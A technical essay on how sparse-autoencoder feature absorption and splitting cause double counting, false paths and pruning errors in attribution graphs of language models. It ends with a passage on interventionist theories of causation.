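# Redundant paths and double counting in circuits built from logically overlapping features

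## Features, latents and circuits, and how two latents come to overlap in meaning

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out, from the numbers inside a trained neural network, the steps by which the network produces its output. It often describes these steps as a circuit, a graph whose nodes are internal components and whose edges show how strongly one component affects another. For large language models, researchers now often take the nodes from a learned dictionary, a set of thousands or even millions of units that each become active on certain inputs. A person or another model labels each unit based on those inputs, for example "starts with S". A circuit of labeled units reads almost like an explanation in words, but many of the labels overlap in meaning, which makes the circuit harder to interpret.

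The label "short" implies the label "starts with S", because the word "short" begins with S. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied pairs like this with a spelling task. They showed a language model a few completed lines of the form "tartan has the first letter: T", then an unfinished line, and looked for the internal units that made the model produce the right letter. If the unfinished line contains "short", the circuit for the answer S might include a node for each label. A reader who adds up the two paths to the answer may then credit the model with two pieces of evidence, when one follows from the other. If only the "short" node turns up, the reader may conclude that the model has memorised the spelling of this word and applies a general rule to "snake" and "sister", although it may well represent the initial S in the same way for all three. Chanin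 and colleagues found the second case in Gemma-2-2B, and warned that a description of the model's behaviour may need many more units than expected.

### Activations, dictionaries and circuits

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for each token. Each layer reads this vector, called the residual stream, and adds its output to it. The vector's values on a particular input are called activations. Inside each layer, attention moves information from one token to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at a single token. A common hypothesis is that models represent concepts as directions in activation space, and that they fit in more concepts than the space has dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly. If so, single neurons will respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor nodes for a circuit.

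The sparse autoencoder is the usual remedy. It is a small network with one hidden layer, which researchers train on the activations of the model they want to study. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give its basic form, which in slightly simplified notation is:

h = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dh + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|h₁| + |h₂| + …)

Here x is an activation vector. The encoder E turns it into a long list h of non-negative numbers (ReLU replaces negative values with zero), and the decoder D turns the list back into an approximation x̂ of the original. The first term of the loss measures the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the sum of the numbers in h, so training favours describing each activation with only a few active (non-zero) units. Training normally also holds each column of D at length one. Without that constraint, the penalty could be made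 very small just by scaling h down and D up.

Each unit in the hidden layer is a latent. Chanin and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for an idealised, human-interpretable concept that the model represents in its activations, which a latent may or may not match. *C²R* (2026) describes the ideal as a one-to-one mapping, with one latent for each meaningful feature. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) instead use "feature" for the unit itself, because they think the word better captures the unit's role in a computation. Discussions of overlap need to keep these two senses separate. The feature "short" implies the feature "starts with S" because of how the word is spelled, but whether the two corresponding latents fire together depends on what a particular dictionary learned in training.

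A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the same activations it reads. A transcoder reads the input of an MLP and reconstructs its output, so its latents stand in for a step of computation. Each transcoder in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) covers one MLP and has 163,840 latents. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer variant, in which a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the reconstructed MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Overlap remains a problem with transcoders. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose found that transcoders leave gaps in their general latents about as often as sparse autoencoders do, though they call their measurements noisy.

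A researcher can use a dictionary to draw the circuit for one prompt. In the graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, the nodes are the latents active on that prompt, the input tokens, the candidate outputs, and error nodes, which represent the part of the activation that the dictionary does not reconstruct. The researcher tests a node by ablating it. Chanin and colleagues insert the autoencoder into the model, add the reconstruction error back to keep the model's output unchanged, set one latent to zero, and measure the change in a score. The score is the model's raw output (its logit) for the correct letter minus the average logit of the other 25 letters.

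### Four forms of overlap on one input

Suppose a dictionary ought to contain one latent for "starts with S" and another for the token "short". In the simplest case, both latents fire on "short", and each adds its own direction to the reconstruction. Someone labelling the dictionary would hope for this, but Karvonen and colleagues point out that it is wasteful, because "short" already implies an initial S and the general latent does not need to fire too.

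In partial absorption, the decoder column of the "short" latent contains part of the "starts with S" direction as well as its own. The general latent supplies the rest, firing more weakly than it does on other S-words. When Karvonen and colleagues inspected dictionaries by hand, they often saw this pattern, and they also often saw several specific latents sharing the general direction. In some dictionaries, most cases of absorption showed one or both patterns.

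In full absorption, the "short" latent carries the entire general direction. The "starts with S" latent doesn't fire on "short", so its real meaning is "starts with S, except for 'short'". Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a latent for US cities other than New York and Los Angeles. *Tree SAE* (2026) calls such gaps systematic "blind spots". They are hard to notice because the examples on which a latent fires don't include the tokens it misses. A latent that fires on 95% of the tokens beginning with S will therefore look like an S-detector to anyone who studies those examples.

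Splitting, the fourth form, leaves no general latent. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a "punctuation marks" latent that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks, even though the model may rely on the broader category. In Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for those that begin with a capital "L". They do not regard this as much of a problem, since both latents are easy to find. Ameisen and colleagues found a less clean split. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and found no latent that was active on all twelve. Each candidate covered only some of the prompts, and the coverage tended to shrink as the dictionary grew.

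*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) puts the difference in terms of sets. A broad latent has split if several specific latents, firing on nearly disjoint sets of inputs, together cover roughly the set on which the broad one fired. Absorption occurs if the general latent fails to fire on some non-negligible part of its subcase. This second definition is all-or-nothing for any given input, so it passes over partial absorption, where the general latent is weak but still on. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, goes further and treats absorption as a kind of splitting, in which one of the siblings happens to be "none of the other subcases". Mathematically that seems right. For someone reading a circuit there is still a practical difference, because after a split no node bears the general label, whereas after absorption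 such a node exists, works on most prompts, and drops out of the graph on a few of them without warning. (The vocabulary is also still moving. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for almost the reverse case, in which a parent direction replaces its children, and they distinguish three notions of the word.)

### Why a sparsity penalty favours absorption

Chanin and colleagues give a small construction that shows where the pressure comes from. Let f₁ be the direction of the general feature and f₂ the direction of the subcase, both of length one and at right angles to each other. The subcase never occurs without the general feature, so the model's activation is either zero, f₁ alone, or f₁ + f₂. Two latents have to represent these inputs. A number δ between 0 and 1, the absorption strength, sets how much of the general direction the subcase latent has taken over:

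| Latent | Encoder vector | Decoder vector |
|---|---|---|
| General | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ |
| Subcase | f₂ | f₂ + δf₁ |

To get a latent's activation, take the dot product of its encoder vector with the input and replace a negative result with zero. On the input f₁, the general latent comes out at 1 and the subcase latent at 0, and the reconstruction is f₁, as it should be. On f₁ + f₂ the general latent's activation is 1 − δ, because the −δf₂ in its encoder now meets an f₂ in the input, and the subcase latent's activation is 1. The reconstruction is

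(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂.

The δ terms cancel, so reconstruction is perfect for any value of δ. The first term of the loss is therefore the same for a clean pair of latents (δ = 0) and for full absorption (δ = 1).

The penalty does. Write p₁₁ for the probability that both features are present and p₁₀ for the probability that the general feature occurs alone. The two activations add up to 2 − δ in the first case and to 1 in the second, so the expected sparsity cost is

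p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀.

Each unit of δ lowers this by p₁₁. As long as the subcase sometimes occurs and λ is above zero, the loss falls steadily as absorption increases and is lowest at δ = 1. Lowering λ makes the slope gentler but does not change its direction. *C²R* attributes the problem to training, which computes the penalty one input at a time. Such an objective does not reward a general latent for behaving consistently across all the inputs to which its label applies.

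Suppose the general feature is present on 25% of inputs and the subcase on 5%. Then p₁₁ is 0.05 and p₁₀ is 0.20, and the cost drops from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption, a saving of one sixth. This overstates the saving somewhat, because the decoder vector f₂ + δf₁ has length √(1 + δ²) and the construction does not penalize the extra length. If training holds decoder columns at length one, the subcase latent has to fire at √(1 + δ²) to achieve the same reconstruction. The cost then becomes p₁₁(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)) + p₁₀, which still decreases as δ rises to 1, but only to about 0.27.

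Researchers can measure a counterpart of δ in a real dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues train a linear classifier, or probe, to find the direction in which the model represents a word's first letter. They then measure what fraction of the dictionary's contribution along that direction comes from absorbing latents rather than the main latents for the letter. In the two-latent example, with f₁ as the probe direction and f₁ + f₂ as the input, the absorbing latent contributes δ and the main latent contributes 1 − δ, so this fraction is δ.

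### Trained toy models, and what the proof assumes

The proof compares only the members of one hand-picked family of encoders and decoders, so it does not establish that training ends up in that family. Chanin and colleagues tested this separately on artificial data with four features, which had random orthogonal directions in a 50-dimensional space and always appeared at magnitude 1. One feature occurred on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with four latents and an L1 penalty on 100 million such activations. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four, one per latent. The researchers then made one of the 5% features depend on the 25% feature, so that it occurred only alongside it, while keeping its overall rate at 5%. This produced full absorption, in which the latent for the 25% feature stopped firing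 whenever the dependent feature was present, and the decoder column of the dependent feature's latent became a combination of both directions. The autoencoder recovered the two unrelated features as cleanly as before.

In that experiment, every feature had a fixed strength and the implication always held. Chanin and colleagues relaxed each condition in turn, and partial absorption appeared both times. Of the inputs they report, the table shows those where the subcase feature was present.

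| Training data | General feature | Subcase feature | General latent | Subcase latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General feature varies in strength | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| General feature varies in strength | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| General feature varies in strength | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.26 |
| Subcase sometimes occurs alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| Subcase sometimes occurs alone | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 |

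Subtraction explains the first three rows. The general latent supplies 0.22 when the general feature is at 1.00 and 0.12 when it is at 0.90, which leaves 0.78 for the subcase latent in both cases. A latent has only one decoder vector, so the subcase latent adds the same amount of the general direction every time the subcase appears, and the general latent supplies the rest. At 0.75 there is nothing left to supply, so the general latent does not fire. The same dictionary can therefore show partial absorption on one input and full absorption on another, depending on how strongly the model represents the general feature.

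The last two rows come from data in which the subcase occurred on its own 5% of the time. The same subtraction gives a lower δ of about 0.33. (The subcase latent's activations of 1.27 and 1.05 also match what length-one decoder columns would give for δ = 0.78 and δ = 0.33.) The construction suggests why absorption is weaker when implication is looser. If the input is f₂ alone, the subcase latent still adds its share of f₁ to the reconstruction, which produces a squared error of δ². In the bottom row, that share is about 0.3. The proof excludes this error by assuming strict implication, so that f₂ never occurs without f₁.

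Absorption can also occur without an L1 penalty. Many recent dictionaries instead keep a fixed number of the largest activations and set the others to zero. Chanin and colleagues trained one of these (a batch TopK autoencoder, with an average of two active latents per input) on twelve artificial features and found an equally clear pattern of absorption. In the two-latent construction, both latents are active for every δ below 1, so a limit on the number of active latents, unlike an L1 penalty, rewards only complete absorption. One of the two latents is then inactive, and the dictionary can activate another to reconstruct something else.

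The remaining assumption is that the two directions are at right angles, which may not hold in real models. Dorrell's analysis drops this assumption. It studies dictionary learning without the limits of any particular encoder and derives a condition that every locally optimal dictionary must meet. Roughly, the cosine between two latents' decoder directions must lie within a range that depends on how much one latent's activity varies while the other is off. Dorrell's example is "dog" and "labrador". Whenever the "dog" latent is off, the "labrador" latent is off too, so its activity does not vary and the range shrinks to a single value. That value is the cosine of two identical directions, in which case there is really only one latent. A strictly nested pair is therefore unstable at every other angle. This holds whether training fixes the length of the decoder columns or multiplies it into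 the penalty, since the two problems have the same solutions up to scaling.

Under this theory, a well-trained dictionary should rarely contain two latents that have their own directions but where one fires only when the other does. Dorrell looked for violations in a sparse autoencoder for the small language model GPT-2, testing 14 million pairs drawn from about 3,700 of its more active latents, and found none on the kind of web text used in training. Violations did appear when the same autoencoder ran on French or German Wikipedia or on computer code, and they tended to be nested pairs. On French text, a latent for French loan words was active every time a latent for words like "as" was. The condition is also narrow, because a pair can pass if the subcase latent fires without the general one on just a few inputs. Both latents can therefore still fire in a circuit, and a reader could count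 the same evidence twice, when the implication between the latents is only approximate or the prompt is unlike the dictionary's training text.

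## How overlap changes the edges and the pruning of an attribution graph

Whether an attribution graph counts the evidence from two overlapping latents twice depends on how its edge values are computed and which edges remain after pruning.

### Edges that add up

Ameisen and colleagues build an attribution graph by running the model on one prompt, then freezing the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values from that run. The attention patterns set how much each token takes from earlier tokens, and the denominators are the numbers by which the model divides its activations to control their size. They also replace the MLPs with latents. Everything between the output of one latent and the input of a later one is then linear, so if the first latent fired twice as strongly, the later one would receive exactly twice as much from it. The only remaining non-linear step is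 the one that turns each latent's total input into its activation.

The edge from a source latent s to a target latent t is

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the source's activation on this prompt and w(s→t) is the virtual weight, the amount by which t's input grows for each unit of s's activation. To find the virtual weight, start with the direction that s writes (its decoder vector), carry it through the residual stream and the frozen attention to t's layer and token, and take the dot product with the direction that t reads (its encoder vector). A cross-layer latent writes to several layers, so its virtual weight is a sum over them. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, which presents an open-source library for making these graphs, contrast such exact edges with the faster but cruder estimates of earlier gradient-based methods.

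The edges into t come from the prompt's tokens, the active latents of earlier layers, and the error nodes. They add up to t's pre-activation, the total input it receives before the activation function applies, so no input is counted twice. If "short" and "starts with S" both have edges to t, those two edges and all the others still add up to the pre-activation.

An attribution graph that freezes attention can't show why the model attended to a particular token. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* with a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The original kind of graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show why attention went to that name. If an overlapping pair of latents helped to steer attention, the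 graph would not show that either.

### One overlapping pair, worked through

The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. The example uses the two-latent dictionary from the proof about absorption. The general latent reads f₁ − δf₂ and writes f₁, while the subcase latent reads f₂ and writes f₂ + δf₁. The dictionary sits on the residual stream halfway through a model, so everything that passes from the earlier layers to the later ones goes through a latent or the error node.

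Two earlier sources are each active at strength 1. Source s₁ writes f₁ and source s₂ writes f₂. On the token "short", for example, s₁ might supply the first letter and s₂ the identity of the word. The target t, which might promote the answer S, reads only f₁, so in the model itself t depends on s₁ alone.

| Edge | Calculation | Weight | At δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ → general | f₁ · (f₁ − δf₂) | 1 | 1 |
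| s₂ → general | f₂ · (f₁ − δf₂) | −δ | −0.5 |
| s₁ → subcase | f₁ · f₂ | 0 | 0 |
| s₂ → subcase | f₂ · f₂ | 1 | 1 |
| general → t | (1 − δ) f₁ · f₁ | 1 − δ | 0.5 |
| subcase → t | (f₂ + δf₁) · f₁ | δ | 0.5 |

The two edges into t add up to 1 whatever the value of δ, so absorption moves credit from the general latent to the subcase latent without creating any. A reader who adds up the edges will therefore see one reason for the answer S, split between two nodes, rather than the two reasons that counting nodes would suggest.

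*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) generalizes this result. It compares a dictionary that keeps the general and the specific feature in separate latents with one that merges them into a single latent wherever they occur together. If the two activations are proportional on those inputs, the combined contribution is the same in both dictionaries, so any target that reads the residual stream linearly receives the same total from either.

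Chanin and colleagues measured a similar case in a layer-3 dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, where the main "starts with S" latent does not fire on "short". The "short" latent's decoder vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction that a probe finds for an initial S, about a fifth of the main latent's similarity. But the "short" latent fires at about five times the main latent's magnitude, so it adds a similar amount of that direction to the residual stream. Because an edge multiplies activation by weight, a latent that looks only slightly related to a feature can still receive most of the attribution for it.

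### False paths and apparent inhibition

Further back in the graph, source s₂ now has two paths to t, neither of which corresponds to anything the model does. Both come from the way the dictionary divides up f₁. Along the path through the general latent, s₂ contributes −δ, because it lowers that latent by δ and each unit of the latent adds 1 to t. Along the path through the subcase latent, it contributes +δ. The two contributions cancel, which gives the correct total of zero.

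The edge of −δ also looks like inhibition, as if the identity of the word "short" were, oddly, suppressing "starts with S". The edge is correct for the latent, since the general latent would rise from 1 − δ to 1 without s₂. But the amount of f₁ in the residual stream would stay the same, so it is wrong to read the edge as inhibition of the feature.

Models do contain real inhibition. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, Ameisen and colleagues found that latents for known entities suppress "can't answer" latents. A probe could help distinguish real inhibition from negative edges created by the dictionary. If removing the source raises the general latent's activation but leaves the probe's reading of the general feature unchanged, the negative edge comes from the dictionary. If the probe's reading also rises, the source was suppressing the feature itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026),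 a review of the field, describes a related check for absorption, which looks for inputs where the probe responds strongly, the general latent is inactive, and another active latent's direction aligns with the probe.

The analysis in *Tree SAE* gives a theoretical reason to expect such edges outside the two-latent construction. When a parent and a child latent are trained with the reconstruction loss, each latent's encoder at convergence is roughly its own decoder direction minus a multiple of the other's decoder direction. In a graph, this could produce negative edges in both directions, so that s₁ also appears to inhibit the subcase latent.

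How much of this appears depends on the kind of graph. Kamath and colleagues train dictionaries on the residual stream at every layer, so all paths pass through latents, as in the example. But they ignore the encoders and compute each edge from the decoder vectors and activations of both latents. The edge from s₂ to the general latent is then zero because f₁ and f₂ are at right angles, so the apparent inhibition disappears. The false path through the subcase latent remains, and nothing cancels it any longer. A new edge also appears from s₁ to the subcase latent, because that latent's decoder vector contains some f₁.

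Transcoder graphs do use encoders, so the −δ edge can occur in them. But their latents replace only the MLPs, and s₁ may also have a direct edge to t along the residual stream. The dictionary cannot distort that edge. The false paths affect only the part of the influence that passes through an MLP, and the size of that part varies from prompt to prompt.

### When an error node takes the surplus

So far the general latent has fired more weakly to make room for the subcase latent. Suppose instead that its encoder is simply f₁, so it fires at full strength, while the subcase latent's decoder still carries δf₁. The reconstruction is then

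f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = (1 + δ)f₁ + f₂,

which contains too much f₁, so the error node has to hold −δf₁. Three edges therefore reach t: 1 from the general latent, δ from the subcase latent, and −δ from the error node. They still add up to 1.

This time the latents alone overstate the evidence. At δ = 0.5 their edges to t add up to 1.5, so a reader who leaves out the error nodes, as people often do because these nodes have no labels, will count half of the evidence twice. Even adding up the signed paths from s₂ gives the wrong answer, because the path through the subcase latent contributes +δ, while the balancing −δ comes from an error node with no incoming edges. That error exists only because s₂ made the subcase latent fire, but the graph doesn't show this dependence.

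In Chanin and colleagues' toy model where the subcase sometimes occurs alone, the inputs where it does have a similar surplus of about 0.3. In a graph, a target that reads the general direction would receive about +0.3 from the latent and −0.3 from the error node. It is unknown how often this happens in large dictionaries. An error node combines everything the dictionary missed at one layer and token, so a reader cannot tell from its edge whether it offsets an overlap or represents a feature with no latent.

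### How pruning chooses what to show

An unpruned graph is far too large to read. Around a hundred latents can be active on each token, and Ameisen and colleagues report that even short prompts can produce millions of edges. Their pruning procedure ranks nodes by how much they influence the output along all paths, not just the direct ones:

1. Replace every edge weight by its absolute value.
2. Divide the edges into each node by their sum, so that they add up to 1. Put the results in a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source.
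3. Add up the paths of every length: B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it.
4. Read off each node's influence on the outputs, weighting the outputs by their probabilities. Go down the list from the most influential node and keep nodes until they account for about 80% of the total.
5. Repeat the calculation on the smaller graph. Score each edge by its share multiplied by the influence of its target, and keep edges until they account for about 98% of the total.

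The series in step 3 is finite because edges only run forward through the layers. The procedure typically leaves about 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues describe their thresholds as arbitrary, chosen by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph readable. Others have adopted the method with small changes. For example, *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) uses thresholds of 80% and 95%, which cut one graph for a GPT-2 model from 459 latents to 82.

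### What absolute values do to cancelling paths

The first step discards the signs, and the two false paths from s₂ cancel only if the signs are there. In the worked example, the inputs to the general latent have sizes 1 and δ. After normalisation, s₁ has a share of 1/(1 + δ) and s₂ a share of δ/(1 + δ). The subcase latent gets all its input from s₂. The influence of s₂ on t is therefore

(1 − δ) × δ/(1 + δ) + δ × 1 = 2δ/(1 + δ).

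At δ = 0.5, the false source's share is two thirds, although its true effect is zero. Source s₁, which has all the real effect, gets one third. The two sources tie at δ = 1/3, and the false source ranks higher for larger δ.

Ameisen and colleagues mention an alternative first step that sets negative weights to zero. This removes the false inhibition but keeps the false positive path, so the influence of s₂ falls to δ. With the decoder-only edges of Kamath and colleagues and the same pruning, the influence is δ/(1 + δ). The table compares the three methods. Its last two values of δ appeared in the toy models of Chanin and colleagues, but the influences are calculated from the example.

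| Absorption strength δ | True influence of s₂ | Absolute values | Negatives set to zero | Decoder-only edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.33 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.78 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.44 |

With absolute values and δ = 0.5, the four nodes behind t have influences of 0.67 (s₂), 0.50 (general), 0.50 (subcase) and 0.33 (s₁). An 80% threshold keeps s₂ and one of the two middle latents, and drops s₁. A threshold is crude on so small a graph, and a real graph would have many other nodes to cut first, but s₁ ranks last here even though it is the only real cause of t.

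Keeping the signs would solve the problem at δ = 0.5. If the inputs to each node are divided by their signed sum, the general latent's inputs become 2 and −1, and the influences on t become 1 for s₁ and 0 for s₂. But the signed sum is 1 − δ, which shrinks towards zero as absorption becomes complete. At δ = 0.99 the shares are 100 and −99, and any small error elsewhere in the graph would outweigh the result. At δ = 1 the general latent does not fire, so the graph contains neither it nor the cancelling path, and s₂ gets all the credit even when the signs are kept.

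Signed sums can also hide real effects. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in image-generating diffusion models, merges the nodes for one latent at different image positions by summing their edges. A latent that raises the target at one position and lowers it at another then gets a small edge, even if both effects are large. Summing absolute values avoids this, but the example above shows the problems that ignoring signs can cause. For circuits made of individual weights, *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) similarly cautions that ranking by absolute attribution can select connections whose effects oppose each other.

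One partial remedy is to combine signed contributions before taking absolute values. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath et al., 2025) does this when scoring pruned graphs, by adding each removed latent's output to the error node at the same layer and token. If pruning removed both latents in the example, their outputs would recombine into f₁ + f₂, and t would receive exactly 1 from the error node. This would remove the false paths, but the graph would no longer explain where that input comes from, because error nodes have no incoming edges.

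Changing the thresholds does not remove the false paths either, because they arise in the first step, before any threshold applies. *CIRCUS* (2026) prunes the same graph with many different settings and scores each edge by the fraction of settings under which it survives. This helps identify edges that depend on an arbitrary cut-off, but an edge from s₂ with a high influence score could survive every setting and look very reliable.

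Some evidence suggests that these distortions don't dominate in practice. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effect on later latents with the influence that the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, and in the three graphs they plotted, relatively few pairs combined a large influence with no effect, as s₂ and t would. The test covered all pairs together, though, so it doesn't give a separate figure for latents with overlapping meanings. These might be a small minority whose influence the graphs estimate poorly.

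### Split features and the cut-off

Absorption can give a node too much influence. Pruning evaluates nodes one at a time, so splitting a feature across several weak latents can leave each with too little influence to be kept, even if the feature would easily have passed as one latent.

Ameisen and colleagues give node counts for one acronym prompt that allow a rough estimate of where the cut-off falls:

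| Share of influence kept | Nodes kept |
|---|---|
| 70% | 27 |
| 80% | 55 |
| 90% | 137 |
| 95% | 236 |

Raising the share of influence kept from 70% to 80% adds 28 nodes, which have about 0.36% of the influence each on average. Going from 80% to 90% adds 82 nodes with about 0.12% each. The default cut-off for a single node lies somewhere between these two averages. For example, a single general latent with 0.6% of the influence would stay in the graph, but if six latents shared that influence equally, each would have 0.1% and pruning would remove all six.

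This problem arises when related latents fire together, which they often do in real graphs. Strict splitting doesn't cause it on a single token. In the formal model of *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, the children divide the inputs between them, so exactly one child fires on each input, as strongly as the parent would have. But in another acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found three latents active on the word "Digital" that respond to it in different cases and contexts, all with positive edges to the same later nodes. They also grouped six latents under the label "say D_". Those groups survived pruning, but a reader of the pruned graph can't tell which other groups didn't, and can't group latents into supernodes by hand if pruning has already removed them.

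Each node is a latent at a particular token, which adds to the problem because even an unsplit "punctuation marks" latent would appear as several nodes in a long sentence. Merging nodes across positions, as *DifFRACT* does, would combine them, but it would leave comma and period latents separate because they are different units of the dictionary.

The stability scores of *CIRCUS* would be more informative here. Edges from the six weak latents would appear under loose settings and disappear under strict ones. A cluster of unstable edges from latents with similar labels would be a reason to check for a split feature, although a low score alone could equally mean that the edges don't matter.

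### What an edge between related latents means

A latent receives input only from earlier layers, so two latents in the same layer never have an edge between them. If "short" and "starts with S" are in the same layer's dictionary, the graph cannot show that the first implies the second. They appear on parallel paths, as two unrelated latents would.

Parallel paths can carry separate information. Ameisen and colleagues studied how an 18-layer research model completes a sentence about the sport that Michael Jordan plays, and found one path from the words "plays" and "sport" and another from Jordan's name. Ablating either group of latents had a large effect on the answer but a smaller one on the other group. They took this as confirmation that the paths run in parallel. But two overlapping latents in one layer could pass the same test, because neither feeds into the other, so passing it does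 not show that the evidence is independent.

Across layers, an edge can run from a subcase latent to a later, more general one. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, "harmful requests" latents receive input from latents for many specific kinds of harm. The model may be inferring the general category from the specific one. Alternatively, the activation may already have contained both features, with the specific latent's decoder carrying part of the general direction, which the later latent then reads. The edge would be positive in either case.

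A second example uses a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for the partner of Copenhagen. With a separate transcoder for each layer, Ameisen and colleagues saw "Copenhagen" latents activate a "Denmark" latent, after which the two kinds reinforced each other through several layers. Being in Copenhagen implies being in Denmark, so this is a subcase and its general feature exciting each other. With a cross-layer transcoder, the repeated "Copenhagen" latents collapse into latents at the first layer, and the graph no longer shows the back-and-forth. Ameisen and colleagues note that if the underlying model works this way, the simpler graph misrepresents it.

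These are isolated observations. No published study appears to have measured how often attribution graphs contain edges between a general latent and its subcase, how large those edges are, or how many negative edges come from absorption. Such a study would have plenty of graphs to examine, since Lindsey and colleagues reported that people had generated more than 7,000 on the public platform Neuronpedia. They also listed two related open problems, which are finding the suppressive edges that matter and automatically grouping latents that form a hierarchy.

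The results of a survey of this kind would depend on the statistic it used. To find connections that hold across prompts, Ameisen and colleagues multiply the virtual weight between two latents by a measure of how often and how strongly they fire together. This removes large weights between latents that never interact in practice. But under full absorption, the general latent never fires when the subcase does, so the method would give a score of zero to any connection from the subcase's source to the general latent, including the weight that keeps the general latent silent.

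### Telling an inference from a shared direction

For addition, there is an argument that settles the matter. Ameisen and colleagues found that latents for "a number ending in 5" receive input from latents for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8". Each of these pairs implies a sum that ends in 5, so the edges run from subcases to a general feature. Could the general latent have read its answer directly from the two numbers? Its pre-activation would then be one contribution from the first number plus one from the second. Write g(x, y) for this total. It follows that

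g(1, 4) + g(2, 3) = g(1, 3) + g(2, 4).

A latent for "the sum is 5" should fire on both pairs on the left. That makes both terms on the left positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too, and the latent would also wrongly fire on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The latent therefore can't read the sum directly. An intermediate step has to recognise particular combinations and write out the result, as the "6 + 9" latent does, so the edge from that latent to the general one carries new information.

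There is no such proof for first letters and kinds of harm, so a researcher would need an experiment. Steering the subcase latent and measuring the general one would be of almost no use, even though it is the natural choice, because it would confirm the edge under either explanation. Ameisen and colleagues point out that direct edges are nearly certain to pass such a test when attention stays frozen, because the experiment measures the same linear weights that define the edge.

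A probe for the general feature would be more informative. If the probe detects an initial S in the input to an MLP, a subcase latent there may only be passing the information along. If the feature appears in the MLP's output but not in its input, the MLP has computed it. Comparing input and output is especially important for transcoders, because a "short" latent that writes the "starts with S" direction might be how the model looks up the first letter, even though it looks like absorption.

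Another option is to split each edge between latents in adjacent layers into three parts, as Kamath and colleagues do. One part travels through attention, one goes through the MLP, and one is carried over unchanged by the residual stream. A shared direction should appear mainly in the residual part, and an inference that the MLP makes should appear in the MLP part. However, attribution through the MLP is no longer linear in these graphs, which weakens the method where it is needed to detect inferences. Kamath and colleagues warn that the results may hold only very close to the prompt in question.

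The most direct test would remove the general direction from the subcase latent's output and leave the rest in place. If a later general latent then stops activating, it depended on the shared direction. If it still activates and has no other source for the feature, later layers must be deriving the general feature from what remains. Chanin and colleagues ran a version of this test that measured the effect on the model's answer instead of on a later latent. On the token "short", ablating the "short" latent affected the spelling score much more than ablating any other latent. After they removed the probe's "starts with S" direction from the latent, ablating what was left had no significant effect. In this case, the answer depended on a first-letter direction that the latent already carried at layer 3, not on a later inference from the word's identity.

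## Whether a general feature and its subcase can both count as causes

When Gemma-2-2B answers S for the word "short", one true explanation is that the word was "short", and another is that it began with S. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether pairs like this are two causes or one cause described twice, mostly in discussing minds and brains. The theory of causation central to their recent debate has much in common with an ablation experiment.

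### Causation as what an intervention would change

Interventionism is the view that X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. The wrong kind of change can make X look like a cause when it isn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of a barometer, whose reading correlates with storms because both depend on air pressure. Setting the dial by hand does not affect the weather. But if the experimenter always sets the dial to match the air pressure, low readings will still precede storms, and the dial will seem to cause them.

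The philosopher James Woodward published the most detailed version of the theory in 2003. Baumgartner, in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, quotes its main definitions, which in simplified form are:

- X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables, if some possible intervention on X changes Y while every other variable in the set keeps a fixed value.
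- An intervention on X with respect to Y is a manipulation that sets X regardless of X's usual causes, affects Y only by way of X, and is statistically independent of anything else that causes Y by a route avoiding X.

Whether X is a direct cause depends on which variables are in the set. But an experimenter can't make a confounded manipulation count as an intervention by leaving the confounder out of the model, because whether a manipulation is an intervention doesn't depend on which variables are included.

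The intervention need not be practical, or even physically possible. Actually moving the moon might require another massive object, which would itself disturb the tides. But Newtonian theory predicts what the tides would do if the moon alone moved, and Woodward considers that enough to say that the moon causes the tides.

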